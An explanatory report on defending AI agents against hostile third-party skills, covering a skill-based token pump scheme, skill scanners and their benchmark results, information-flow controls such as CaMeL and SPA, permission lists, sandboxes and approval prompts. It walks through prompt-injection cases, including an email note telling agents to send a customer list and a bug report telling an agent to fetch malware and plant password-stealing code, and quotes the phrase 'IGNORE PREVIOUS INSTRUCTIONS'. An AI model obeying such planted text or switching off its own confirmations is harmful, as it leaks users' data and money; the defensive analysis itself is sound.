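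1. The skill instructed each agent to send SOL, the currency of the Solana network, to a wallet that the operator controlled.
2. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought the new token, SENDIT, at its lowest price, before allocating any to the agents.
3. The token launched on pump.fun, a public trading site, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.
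4. The operator could then sell the cheap tokens to those buyers at a higher price.

The operator's advantage came from buying first. Tokens of this kind often start on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with each purchase and lowers it with each sale. Suppose the first block of tokens costs 1 SOL, the second 2 SOL, and so on. The operator buys the first two blocks and later buyers take the next six:

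operator pays: 1 + 2 = 3 SOL

later buyers pay: 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 33 SOL

operator sells two blocks: 8 + 7 = 15 SOL

The operator gains 12 SOL, ignoring fees. The later buyers could now sell their six blocks for only 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 SOL, so they have lost the same 12 SOL between them.

The agents' owners also took a risk, because their money went into the operator's wallet before they received any tokens. Unit 42 refers to several launches but doesn't report how many agents took part or how much anyone lost.

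The scheme didn't require a stolen password or a harmful program. If a user had given the agent a wallet and permission to spend from it, the payment was an ordinary use of that permission. ClawHub's audit checks whether a skill's behaviour matches what users would reasonably expect from its description. A skill that openly offers to pool money for a token launch could pass the audit and still be part of a fraud, because the deception is in what the operator does with the money.

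### Three ways to examine a skill

**Fixed rules** search a skill's files for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. They take less than a second and always produce the same result for the same files. But they can't determine whether a backup tool has a good reason to read private files, and they miss hostile instructions in ordinary wording. In *SkillSecurer*'s test, the rules in Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged only one of 165 skills with inserted attacks, and did so because it contained the phrase "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". Researchers have also altered malicious skills so that they still worked but passed static scanners.

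**Language-model review** uses a model to check whether a skill's instructions and scripts, taken together, fit its purpose. It can recognise a harmful request even in new wording. But legitimate skills also install programs, read keys and tell agents how to behave, so the model has to judge whether each action is justified.

**Running the skill in isolation** tests what it does. The scanner gives an agent a task in a sandbox and records which files and network addresses its commands reach. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology developed SkillDetonate, which works this way. According to *Cloak and Detonate* (2026), SkillDetonate bases its verdict on system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. It also labels sensitive data when the agent reads it and follows the label through later steps,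 even if a program encodes the data before sending it. If the skill creates new instructions while it runs, SkillDetonate has the agent carry those out too.

A recorded action isn't always caused by the skill, since an agent may open an unexpected file by itself. *SkillSentry* (2026) therefore runs each task twice from the same starting point, once with the skill and once without. It supplies fake credentials and private files as bait. It reports only completed effects that did not occur without the skill and went beyond what the skill was supposed to do.

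### Accuracy on a common benchmark

Guo and colleagues tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) later ran their own scanner, SkillLite, on the same benchmark. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
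| Sentry Skill Scanner | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| SkillLite | Rules and small language model | 86.9% | 5.1% |

Adding a language model sharply raised recall for both the Cisco and Sentry scanners, but it also produced more false alarms. In a registry of 10,000 skills with 30 malicious ones, Sentry's full scanner would flag nearly all 30, along with about 2,300 harmless skills. SkillLite would find about 26 and flag about 510 harmless ones. Few registries could manually review thousands of skills, so somewhat lower recall may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms.

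The scanners also have weaknesses that the averages don't show. Tencent's scanner caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. Of the skills that put biased or false content into the agent's answers, Tencent's scanner caught 35.8% and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1%. That category is the benchmark's closest to the financial adviser on ClawHub.

The benchmark favours VirusTotal on false positives. Guo and colleagues took the benign skills from the most downloaded on ClawHub, and these had already passed its screening. Skills that VirusTotal wrongly called malicious may therefore never have reached the test. Recall depends mostly on artificial attacks, because a language model generated 3,214 of the 3,944 malicious skills.

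Results also vary between tests of the same scanner. Cisco's fixed rules detected 35.6% of the malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' test but 25.7% in Ou and colleagues' test, perhaps because the two teams used different versions or settings. Small differences between scanners in the table are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

### SkillLite, SkillSecurer and SkillDetonate

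SkillLite is designed to run on a company's own computers, so that private code doesn't have to go to an outside AI service. Small models tend to miss evidence scattered across a large skill, so SkillLite first uses fixed rules to collect suspicious passages. A small model reads SKILL.md to work out what the skill should need to do, then judges whether the collected evidence fits that purpose. On another benchmark, removing the step that infers the skill's purpose cut recall from 96.1% to 29.2%.

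Ou and colleagues also tested SkillLite on 157 malicious skills from public registries and 299 benign ones. Its recall fell to 73.7%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Most of its errors were missed malicious skills whose sensitive actions seemed to fit their stated purpose. Tencent's scanner detected 87.3% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 16.7% of the benign ones.

SkillSecurer uses a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5, and found all 345 attacks in its developers' tests. The developers counted an attack as found only if the scanner identified the inserted passage, which is stricter than counting any warning about the skill. Cisco's scanner, using the same model, flagged every skill in one of the two test sets but identified the inserted passage in only about 79% of them.

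The perfect score probably overstates how well SkillSecurer would do elsewhere. Its developers chose Sonnet 5 as its model because it had the best result on 165 of the 345 attacks. They generated the other 180 by altering skills in which SkillSecurer had found nothing wrong. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, SkillSecurer found 97.0% of the 165 attacks and 91.7% of the 180.

SkillSecurer also flagged 45 of 130 skills that were probably benign. Reviewers confirmed 74 of its 87 findings as real weaknesses, but none looked like a deliberate attack. Most of these warnings were useful for a developer who wants to fix weak skills, but a registry that wanted to block only malicious skills would have wrongly blocked about a third of the sample by acting on them.

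SkillSecurer can also propose repairs. Its developers attacked five vulnerable skills using six models, and 13 of the 30 attempts succeeded before the repairs, compared with three afterward. In two of those three, SkillSecurer had put a warning in a troubleshooting section that the agent did not read before acting.

Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that SkillDetonate caught 87% of real malicious skills and 97% of synthetic attacks, the latter with a false-positive rate of about 2%. Each test takes about two and a half minutes, which is slow for someone waiting to install a skill but practical for a registry that tests each version once. The 87% isn't directly comparable with SkillLite's 73.7%, because the two tests used different collections of real skills.

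### What a clean verdict covers

A clean verdict applies only to the files and behaviour the scanner examined. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a scanner that reads a skill's Markdown text and sends high-scoring skills to a person for review. Attacks that exist only in bundled code are outside its scope. SkillSecurer reads the whole package, but its design doesn't assume that outside pages will stay the same, so its verdict wouldn't cover a page changed after the review.

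A sandbox test covers only what happens during that run. If the agent skips an instruction, SkillDetonate can't record what that instruction would have done. Help Net Security gives this as the main reason the tool misses real malicious skills. The user's agent may run a different model, receive a different request and follow the instruction. A Linux sandbox also can't run a Mac infostealer, though it can record the download.

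*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) warns that a skill that shows no malicious behaviour in a sandbox may still be malicious. It also distinguishes what the agent reports from what the system records. An agent's claim that it refused to send a file is not evidence that the skill tried to steal one. An upload attempt that the sandbox blocked is much better evidence, and no data leaves the sandbox in the process.

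Even with a complete record, a reviewer must use judgement to identify some harms. For the financial adviser, the record would show a download and an answer, with no private data leaving the computer. For the token scheme, it would show a payment, if the test agent had a wallet with money in it. To recognise either as harmful, the reviewer would need to know about the commissions or the operator's plans.

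### Screening against copied campaigns

VirusTotal's recall was 21.6% on the full benchmark but 87.9% when the test used only real malicious skills, the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub. Most of these skills delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery group. It caught only 9.1% of the skills that stole credentials in other ways.

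Attackers often publish many near-identical skills. Once defenders have identified one copy, a scanner can find the others with little effort and few false alarms. This would protect many users, since large campaigns account for most of the known malicious skills. Guo and colleagues found these skills by starting from public reports of attacks, so the 99.3% figure doesn't measure the chance of catching a new campaign on its first day.

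How well a scanner recognises a copy also depends on what the attacker reused. The TradingView skills had new malware and a new server, so a list of known files and addresses would not have identified them. But their fake prerequisite was familiar, and a rule or language model that looked for that pattern could have caught both. The oversized skill still used ClawHavoc's old server, so a simple search for its address could have found the skill if the scanner had read the file.

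## Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

Scanners miss some hostile skills and models follow some hostile text, so a cautious user has to plan for a hijacked agent. Adversa AI applies Simon Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta" to OpenClaw. Under this idea, an agent is dangerous when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft by indirect injection but not sabotage, because an agent can delete files without sending data out.

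Most useful assistants need all three. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, lets the agent keep them but controls how they combine.

### How CaMeL protects the plan

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides work between two language models. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program that calls tools, but it never sees what the tools return. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call tools or change the program. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

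Suppose Nadia tells her agent, "Send Omar the file he asks for in his latest email." Omar works for a supplier, and an attacker has taken over his account. The email asks for the delivery schedule. A note at the bottom tells AI assistants to send the customer list instead, with a copy to a second address.

1. The privileged model writes four commands: find Omar's latest email, get the name of the requested file from it, open that file, and send it to Omar's address in Nadia's contacts.
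2. The software fetches the email and labels its text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email, falls for the note and returns "customer list" as the file name.
4. The software opens the customer list, whose label allows only company staff to read it.
5. Before sending, the software compares Omar's address with that label and stops.

The software sends nothing to the second address because no command in the program uses it. If the quarantined model had returned "delivery schedule", which suppliers may read, the software would have sent that file. Step 5 protects the customer list only if somebody has labelled it correctly.

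*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that an attacker can also influence the wording of any reply the quarantined model drafts. The reply could then contain private data the model had read or a new injection aimed at the recipient's agent.

### What the flow rules cost

Systems of this kind often give each value two labels, one for confidentiality (how secret it is) and one for integrity (how far the software can trust it). In simplified form, Girrens and Wang allow a value to reach a tool only if both of these hold:

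confidentiality of the value ≤ highest level the tool may receive

integrity of the value ≥ lowest level the tool accepts

A result made from several values takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, and an attacker can't make a value trustworthy by having a model rewrite it.

The integrity rule covers attacks that contain no instruction. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that an agent stores on Monday and pays on Tuesday. If the invoice lists an attacker's bank account, an agent that follows the user's plan exactly will still pay the attacker. The rule blocks the payment because the account number came from an untrusted document. But it also blocks payments to honest suppliers, whose account numbers come from invoices too. It would also block Nadia's request if the mail tool accepted only trusted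 values, because an email determined which file to send.

Girrens and Wang built SPA, which, like CaMeL, fixes the whole plan in advance. SPA checks every flow in the plan before any tool runs. They tested it with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, travel and banking tasks. They also made a version that splits each task into several requests.

| SPA configuration | Tasks completed, single request | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, several requests | Attacks that succeeded |
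|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Fixed plan and flow rules | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the single-request test, the fixed plan alone stopped all but four of 949 attacks. The flow rules stopped those four but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points, mostly because SPA rejected plans that passed untrusted values to sensitive tools. In the other test, two of the attacks counted as successful against the full system were in runs where SPA had rejected the plan, so they are probably scoring errors.

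These results may understate the benefit of the flow rules. The benchmark's attacks mostly insert instructions, which a fixed plan already handles, and Girrens and Wang say the benchmark only weakly tests attacks that pass through stored data and take effect later. All of SPA's configurations plan first, so the comparison doesn't show how many tasks an ordinary agent would have completed.

Less strict rules can recover much of the lost usefulness. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the general flow rules of FIDES, another design in this family, and 62.5% under rules written for individual actions and their inputs. For Nadia, such a rule could let an email determine the file but never the recipient. Somebody has to write these rules for every tool,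 and a mistake in one can let an attack through.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a FIDES rule that lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it, and blocks any outgoing message containing an untrusted link. This should stop the link-preview leak in OpenClaw, provided the software applies the rule to the agent's replies to its owner.

Other drawbacks grow as tasks become less predictable or run longer. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that a plan made in advance can't use what the agent learns along the way, unless the system allows some replanning. An agent asked to "fix whatever is causing the error" can't plan its steps until it reads the error log. In long-running systems, restrictive labels spread from value to value until the agent can do little with its own data. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits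 of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulations, how much usefulness the system lost depended strongly on how its parts were connected.

### A skill is neither a request nor data

CaMeL relies on a clear division between the trusted user request and the untrusted content the agent retrieves, but a third-party skill fits neither category.

If the privileged model reads SKILL.md, a hostile author can write steps into the plan. SPA's labels could make this worse, because SPA gives any fixed value in the plan, such as an address, the same integrity as the user's request, on the assumption that the planner has read only trusted text. A server address copied from a hostile skill would therefore count as trusted.

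If only the quarantined model reads SKILL.md, the skill can supply values but not steps. A skill that lists tax rates by country would still work, but one that explains how to edit a presentation would lose most of its usefulness because it offers steps.

No test in these papers measures that loss for skills, but SPA has a mode that hides a different kind of third-party text, the names and descriptions of installed tools. The planner has to predict which tools it needs without this text, and the software then looks for matches. With the flow rules off, hiding the text cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 14.1%, mainly because the software found no suitable match in about three quarters of the runs. A better matching method might raise the completion rate, so the figure is only a rough guide to the loss from hiding skills.

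The confidentiality rule can still help when a hostile skill has shaped the plan. If the presentation in the October 2025 test had been labeled as readable only by staff, the software could have blocked the upload no matter who wrote that step. But the upload happened inside a script, so checking only the agent's tool calls wouldn't detect it. The software would also have to control what scripts can do.

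### Declared permissions for each skill

Some researchers have proposed limiting skills with permissions like those phones use for apps. The existing `allowed-tools` field doesn't set such limits. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), the standard defines it as a list of tools approved in advance. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes its confirmation prompt, while every other tool remains available. A hostile skill author could therefore use the field to reduce the number of prompts a user sees.

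*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attaches a separate file to each skill that lists the permissions it needs, such as reading files or posting data to the web. Each entry can carry limits, such as "only in the project folder". Before every tool call, the agent's software has SkillGuard compare the action with the list. For a shell command, a second model first reads the command and any script the command starts to work out which permissions they need.

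One test used a Word-document skill with a backup script that secretly uploaded the file. SkillGuard blocked the script because the skill's list of permissions didn't include posting to the web. This relied on the second model interpreting the script correctly, but not on the agent's model recognising the attack.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 cases from SKILL-INJECT with three agents. Each cell shows the result without and then with SkillGuard.

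| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

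SkillGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Codex gained the most protection but completed 32 tasks instead of 40, and its average run took 365 seconds instead of 190. Claude Code's runs became shorter because it tended to stop after a refusal. Across the three agents, the models processed about a quarter more text with SkillGuard.

Many of the remaining attacks used permissions the skill legitimately had. In one case, the attacker told an email skill to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Forwarding needs the same permissions as sending, so SkillGuard allowed it. Pan and colleagues suggest adding lists of permitted web domains. That would stop a document skill from contacting an unknown server, but it wouldn't stop this attack, since the forwarded mail goes through the usual mail service. To stop it, the list would have to name permitted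 recipients.

The test also assumes an honest permission list. Two of the researchers wrote each list from the clean version of the skill, before the attack was added, so the test resembles a case in which someone tampers with a good skill. A hostile author who writes both the skill and its list could declare web access, and many users would accept it. The list would still be useful, because a reviewer could ask why a document editor needs to post to the web, but software alone couldn't determine whether the skill needs that access.

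*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which a sandbox guarantees that a skill can't reach any resource outside its declared set, even if it tries to gain more access while running. If the declared set is too broad, the sandbox still allows access to everything in it.

### File and network sandboxes

Some current agents already include a sandbox. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how Claude Code can run shell commands within limits that the operating system enforces. These limits restrict commands to certain folders and approved servers. They also apply to any program a command starts, including scripts that the model never read.

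The file limit stops a hostile command from reading an SSH key outside the project. It can also stop a command from changing a startup file that would later run outside the sandbox. The network limit stops the download of malware and the upload of stolen data, as happened when the altered presentation skill ran in Claude's web interface.

Limiting an agent's file access or network access alone is not enough. Li and colleagues describe a test in which the security company Mitiga published a skill on skills.sh that posed as a testing tool. After four user interactions, the skill had sent a developer's entire codebase to an outside server and left the audit log empty. A file limit wouldn't have prevented this, because a coding agent needs to read the code, but a network limit would have, unless the developer had approved that server.

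Attackers can also steal data through approved servers. If an agent may contact a code-hosting site, an attacker can open an account there and have the agent upload files to it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) discusses EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot reply with an image whose web address contained the user's data. The paper finds that a list of permitted domains does not make Copilot robust against this attack.

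Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's other tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). A dishonest MCP server like postmark-mcp would therefore run outside it. The University of Vermont warns its users that the sandbox's file limits don't apply to the built-in tool for reading files. To protect a key from both shell commands and that tool, the user has to block access to it in both the sandbox and Claude Code's permission rules, or run all of Claude Code inside a container.

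A sandbox sometimes makes legitimate work fail. A build may need a library from a server that isn't on the allowlist, or a file in another folder. Each exception takes time to set up and makes the sandbox a little weaker.

### Separate accounts and credentials the agent can't copy

A **separate account** keeps the agent from having all of its owner's access. If the agent runs under its own account on the computer, the operating system can deny it the owner's private files. A separate machine isolates it further, and Adversa AI advises companies to run OpenClaw agents in dedicated virtual machines, away from computers with live credentials. An agent that handles customer questions can also have its own mailbox, which contains no password resets for the owner's bank. The owner has to share each file or message the agent needs, which is inconvenient if the agent is supposed to help with everything.

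**Keeping credentials outside the agent's process** stops an attacker from copying them. The agent sends its request to a proxy, a small program that runs where the agent can't read its memory or files. The proxy adds the password or token and forwards the request. An injected agent can still misuse the account through the proxy, but the attacker can't take the token and use it later. The proxy can also block certain requests, such as deleting a repository. However, someone has to set up a proxy for each service, and programs that expect a key in a local file may stop working.

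The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends moving OpenClaw's unencrypted credentials into the operating system's keychain. This protects against a thief who only copies files. It is weaker than a proxy because the agent still receives the credentials it uses. Malware can also steal from the keychain, as the infostealer in ClawHavoc did when it took passwords from the Mac's keychain.

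**Short-lived tokens** stop an attacker who collects tokens and tries them days later, but not one who tries them immediately, as the Paperclip attacker apparently did. Whatever renews the tokens also has to stay out of the agent's reach. Long jobs may fail if a token expires partway through.

Narrow permissions complement all three measures. Adversa AI advises against giving an agent "all of Gmail" when it needs only one function. A hijacked agent can't use a read-only mail token to send a fraudulent request to the owner's friends, however long the token stays valid.

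### Approval for named actions

An approval prompt can stop an attack just before the agent sends a message, publishes code or spends money, but only if the user pays attention. Anthropic warns that people who repeatedly click "approve" look less closely at what they are approving, and gives this as a reason to use a sandbox instead. According to Inventive HQ, an IT company, Anthropic has reported that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. This reduction helps only if the sandbox blocks what the user would otherwise have had to catch.

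Confirmation prompts work better when they are reserved for a few actions that are hard to undo and show the important details. Most users can judge "Send customer-list.xlsx to this outside address?" more easily than "Allow this Python command?", which gives them very little information. The software should take the file name and address from the tool call, because an injected model could produce a misleading description of the action.

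An approval should also cover only what the user saw. In the October 2025 test, permission for slide-editing commands carried over to the upload script. SkillGuard can extend an approval to the rest of the session, but it keeps the original limits, so permission to write in the project folder doesn't allow writing elsewhere.

The agent must not be able to change its own approval settings. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes an agent mode in Copilot that asked before running terminal commands but wrote files in the project folder without asking. One of those files held a setting that could turn off every confirmation. Li and colleagues report a related flaw in Claude Code, which its developers have since fixed. A malicious code repository could include settings that ran shell commands before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted it.

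Prompts cost time and make unattended work harder. An agent that works overnight may sit waiting until morning for an answer.

### Who should check a skill

Anthropic advises users to "only install Skills from trusted sources", as quoted by Li and colleagues. According to TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?*, OpenClaw's documentation advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

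ClawHub's audit pages also leave the decision to the user. *Openclaw Sage*, the page for a skill that fetches OpenClaw's documentation, finds the skill consistent with its purpose but advises users to review its configuration examples before copying them and warns against turning on shell or browser tools "unless you understand the exposure". This is sound advice for a system administrator, but a shop owner who wants help with email probably can't follow it.

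A user who reads a skill might spot a fake prerequisite but can still miss harmful instructions. The Paperclip attacker hid the harmful step in a secondary file, and a skill can fetch its real instructions from a web page after the user has read it. Li and colleagues cite a scan by AIR of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822 (12.5%) relied on at least one outside source of instructions that could change. That is far more than users could monitor.

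A trusted source is also hard to recognise. Li and colleagues point out that the marketplaces don't require a verified identity to publish. They want registries to review every skill, verify publishers and reserve names for them. A registry can do this once for all its users, and it can detect when one account has uploaded fifty near-identical skills, which no single user would notice.

A registry can't handle every risk. Harmful skills can get past its screening, as Unit 42 found on ClawHub, and its operators can't know whether a particular company allows automatic backups. Li and colleagues add that calling scanned skills "vetted" in a catalogue overstates what a scan can support.

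Agent developers can enforce limits better, because their software runs each tool call. Li and colleagues ask them to make declared permissions binding, run scripts in a sandbox by default and tie the user's approval to one version of a skill. They suggest asking for approval again only when an update has large enough effects, so that users aren't prompted every time. The software would then have to determine what each update does, which is the same difficult problem as in scanning skills. Measuring the length of the change instead wouldn't work, because the developer of postmark-mcp needed only one line to make the package malicious.

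ChatGPT plugins are a precedent for strict control. OpenAI reviewed them before publication, each plugin could perform only the operations it declared, and its code ran on the provider's servers. OpenAI shut plugins down in April 2024 after low adoption, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the programming knowledge plugins required and their narrow range of functions. Skills became popular with far fewer controls.

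That history is a reason for developers to be careful about removing flexibility, but it doesn't justify leaving the checks to users. Users know best which accounts they want an agent to use, but they can't reasonably inspect every script or notice when a web page changes. A default sandbox also protects people who never read the documentation.

### One agent with full and restricted access

Suppose Tomas runs a small online shop. Customers email him when something on the website breaks, and his agent reads the emails, fixes the code and replies.

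At first the agent runs under his account on his laptop. It can read and send all his mail, run any command and contact any server. It can also use his GitHub token to change all his code, and the website publishes each change automatically.

An attacker sends a bug report about the shopping basket. It contains instructions for the agent to run a "diagnostic tool" from a web address, add a few lines to the login page and send a link to all recent customers. If the model complies, the attacker gets Tomas's credentials and his customers' passwords.

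Tomas then has reports sent to a separate support mailbox, where a quarantined model with no tools turns each one into a short form listing the affected page and the error message. The coding agent now receives the form and works in a container that has a copy of the shop's code but no personal files, passwords or customer data. Tomas deletes the container after each job.

The container can reach only a package registry and a proxy for GitHub. The proxy holds a token that expires after an hour, and it can only propose changes to the shop's repository. Tomas approves each change before it goes live. The agent saves its replies as drafts, and he sends them himself.

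| Attacker's step | With full access | With restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Get the note to the coding agent | The agent reads the whole email | Harder, but the note could survive in the error message |
| Run the "diagnostic tool" | The agent downloads and runs it | The network limit blocks the download |
| Steal keys and passwords | The tool reads them from the laptop | The container holds none |
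| Copy customers' passwords at login | The new code goes live automatically | The new code waits for Tomas's approval |
| Send a link to customers | The agent sends it from his address | The link sits in a draft |

An attacker still has some options, such as having the agent install a malicious package from the approved registry. One such package, browser-use-headless, was briefly available on PyPI. A malicious package would find no credentials in the container, but it could alter the code in the proposed change.

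A hostile skill would get further than the email, because its instructions bypass the form and go straight to the coding agent. The other limits would still apply. The skill's changes to the container would disappear after the job, but the skill would return if Tomas installed it again for the next job.

With this setup, Tomas has to read every change, send every reply and add a server to the list whenever a repair needs one. He also has to keep the container and the proxy working. For a shop with two bug reports a week, that may be more work than fixing the bugs himself, and he might reasonably drop the form and the proxy but keep the container and the approval.

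The approval is also where the restricted set-up is most likely to fail. Lines that copy passwords would look out of place in a repair to the shopping basket, but a small error in the basket's own code, such as one that lets a customer change the price, would be much easier to miss.
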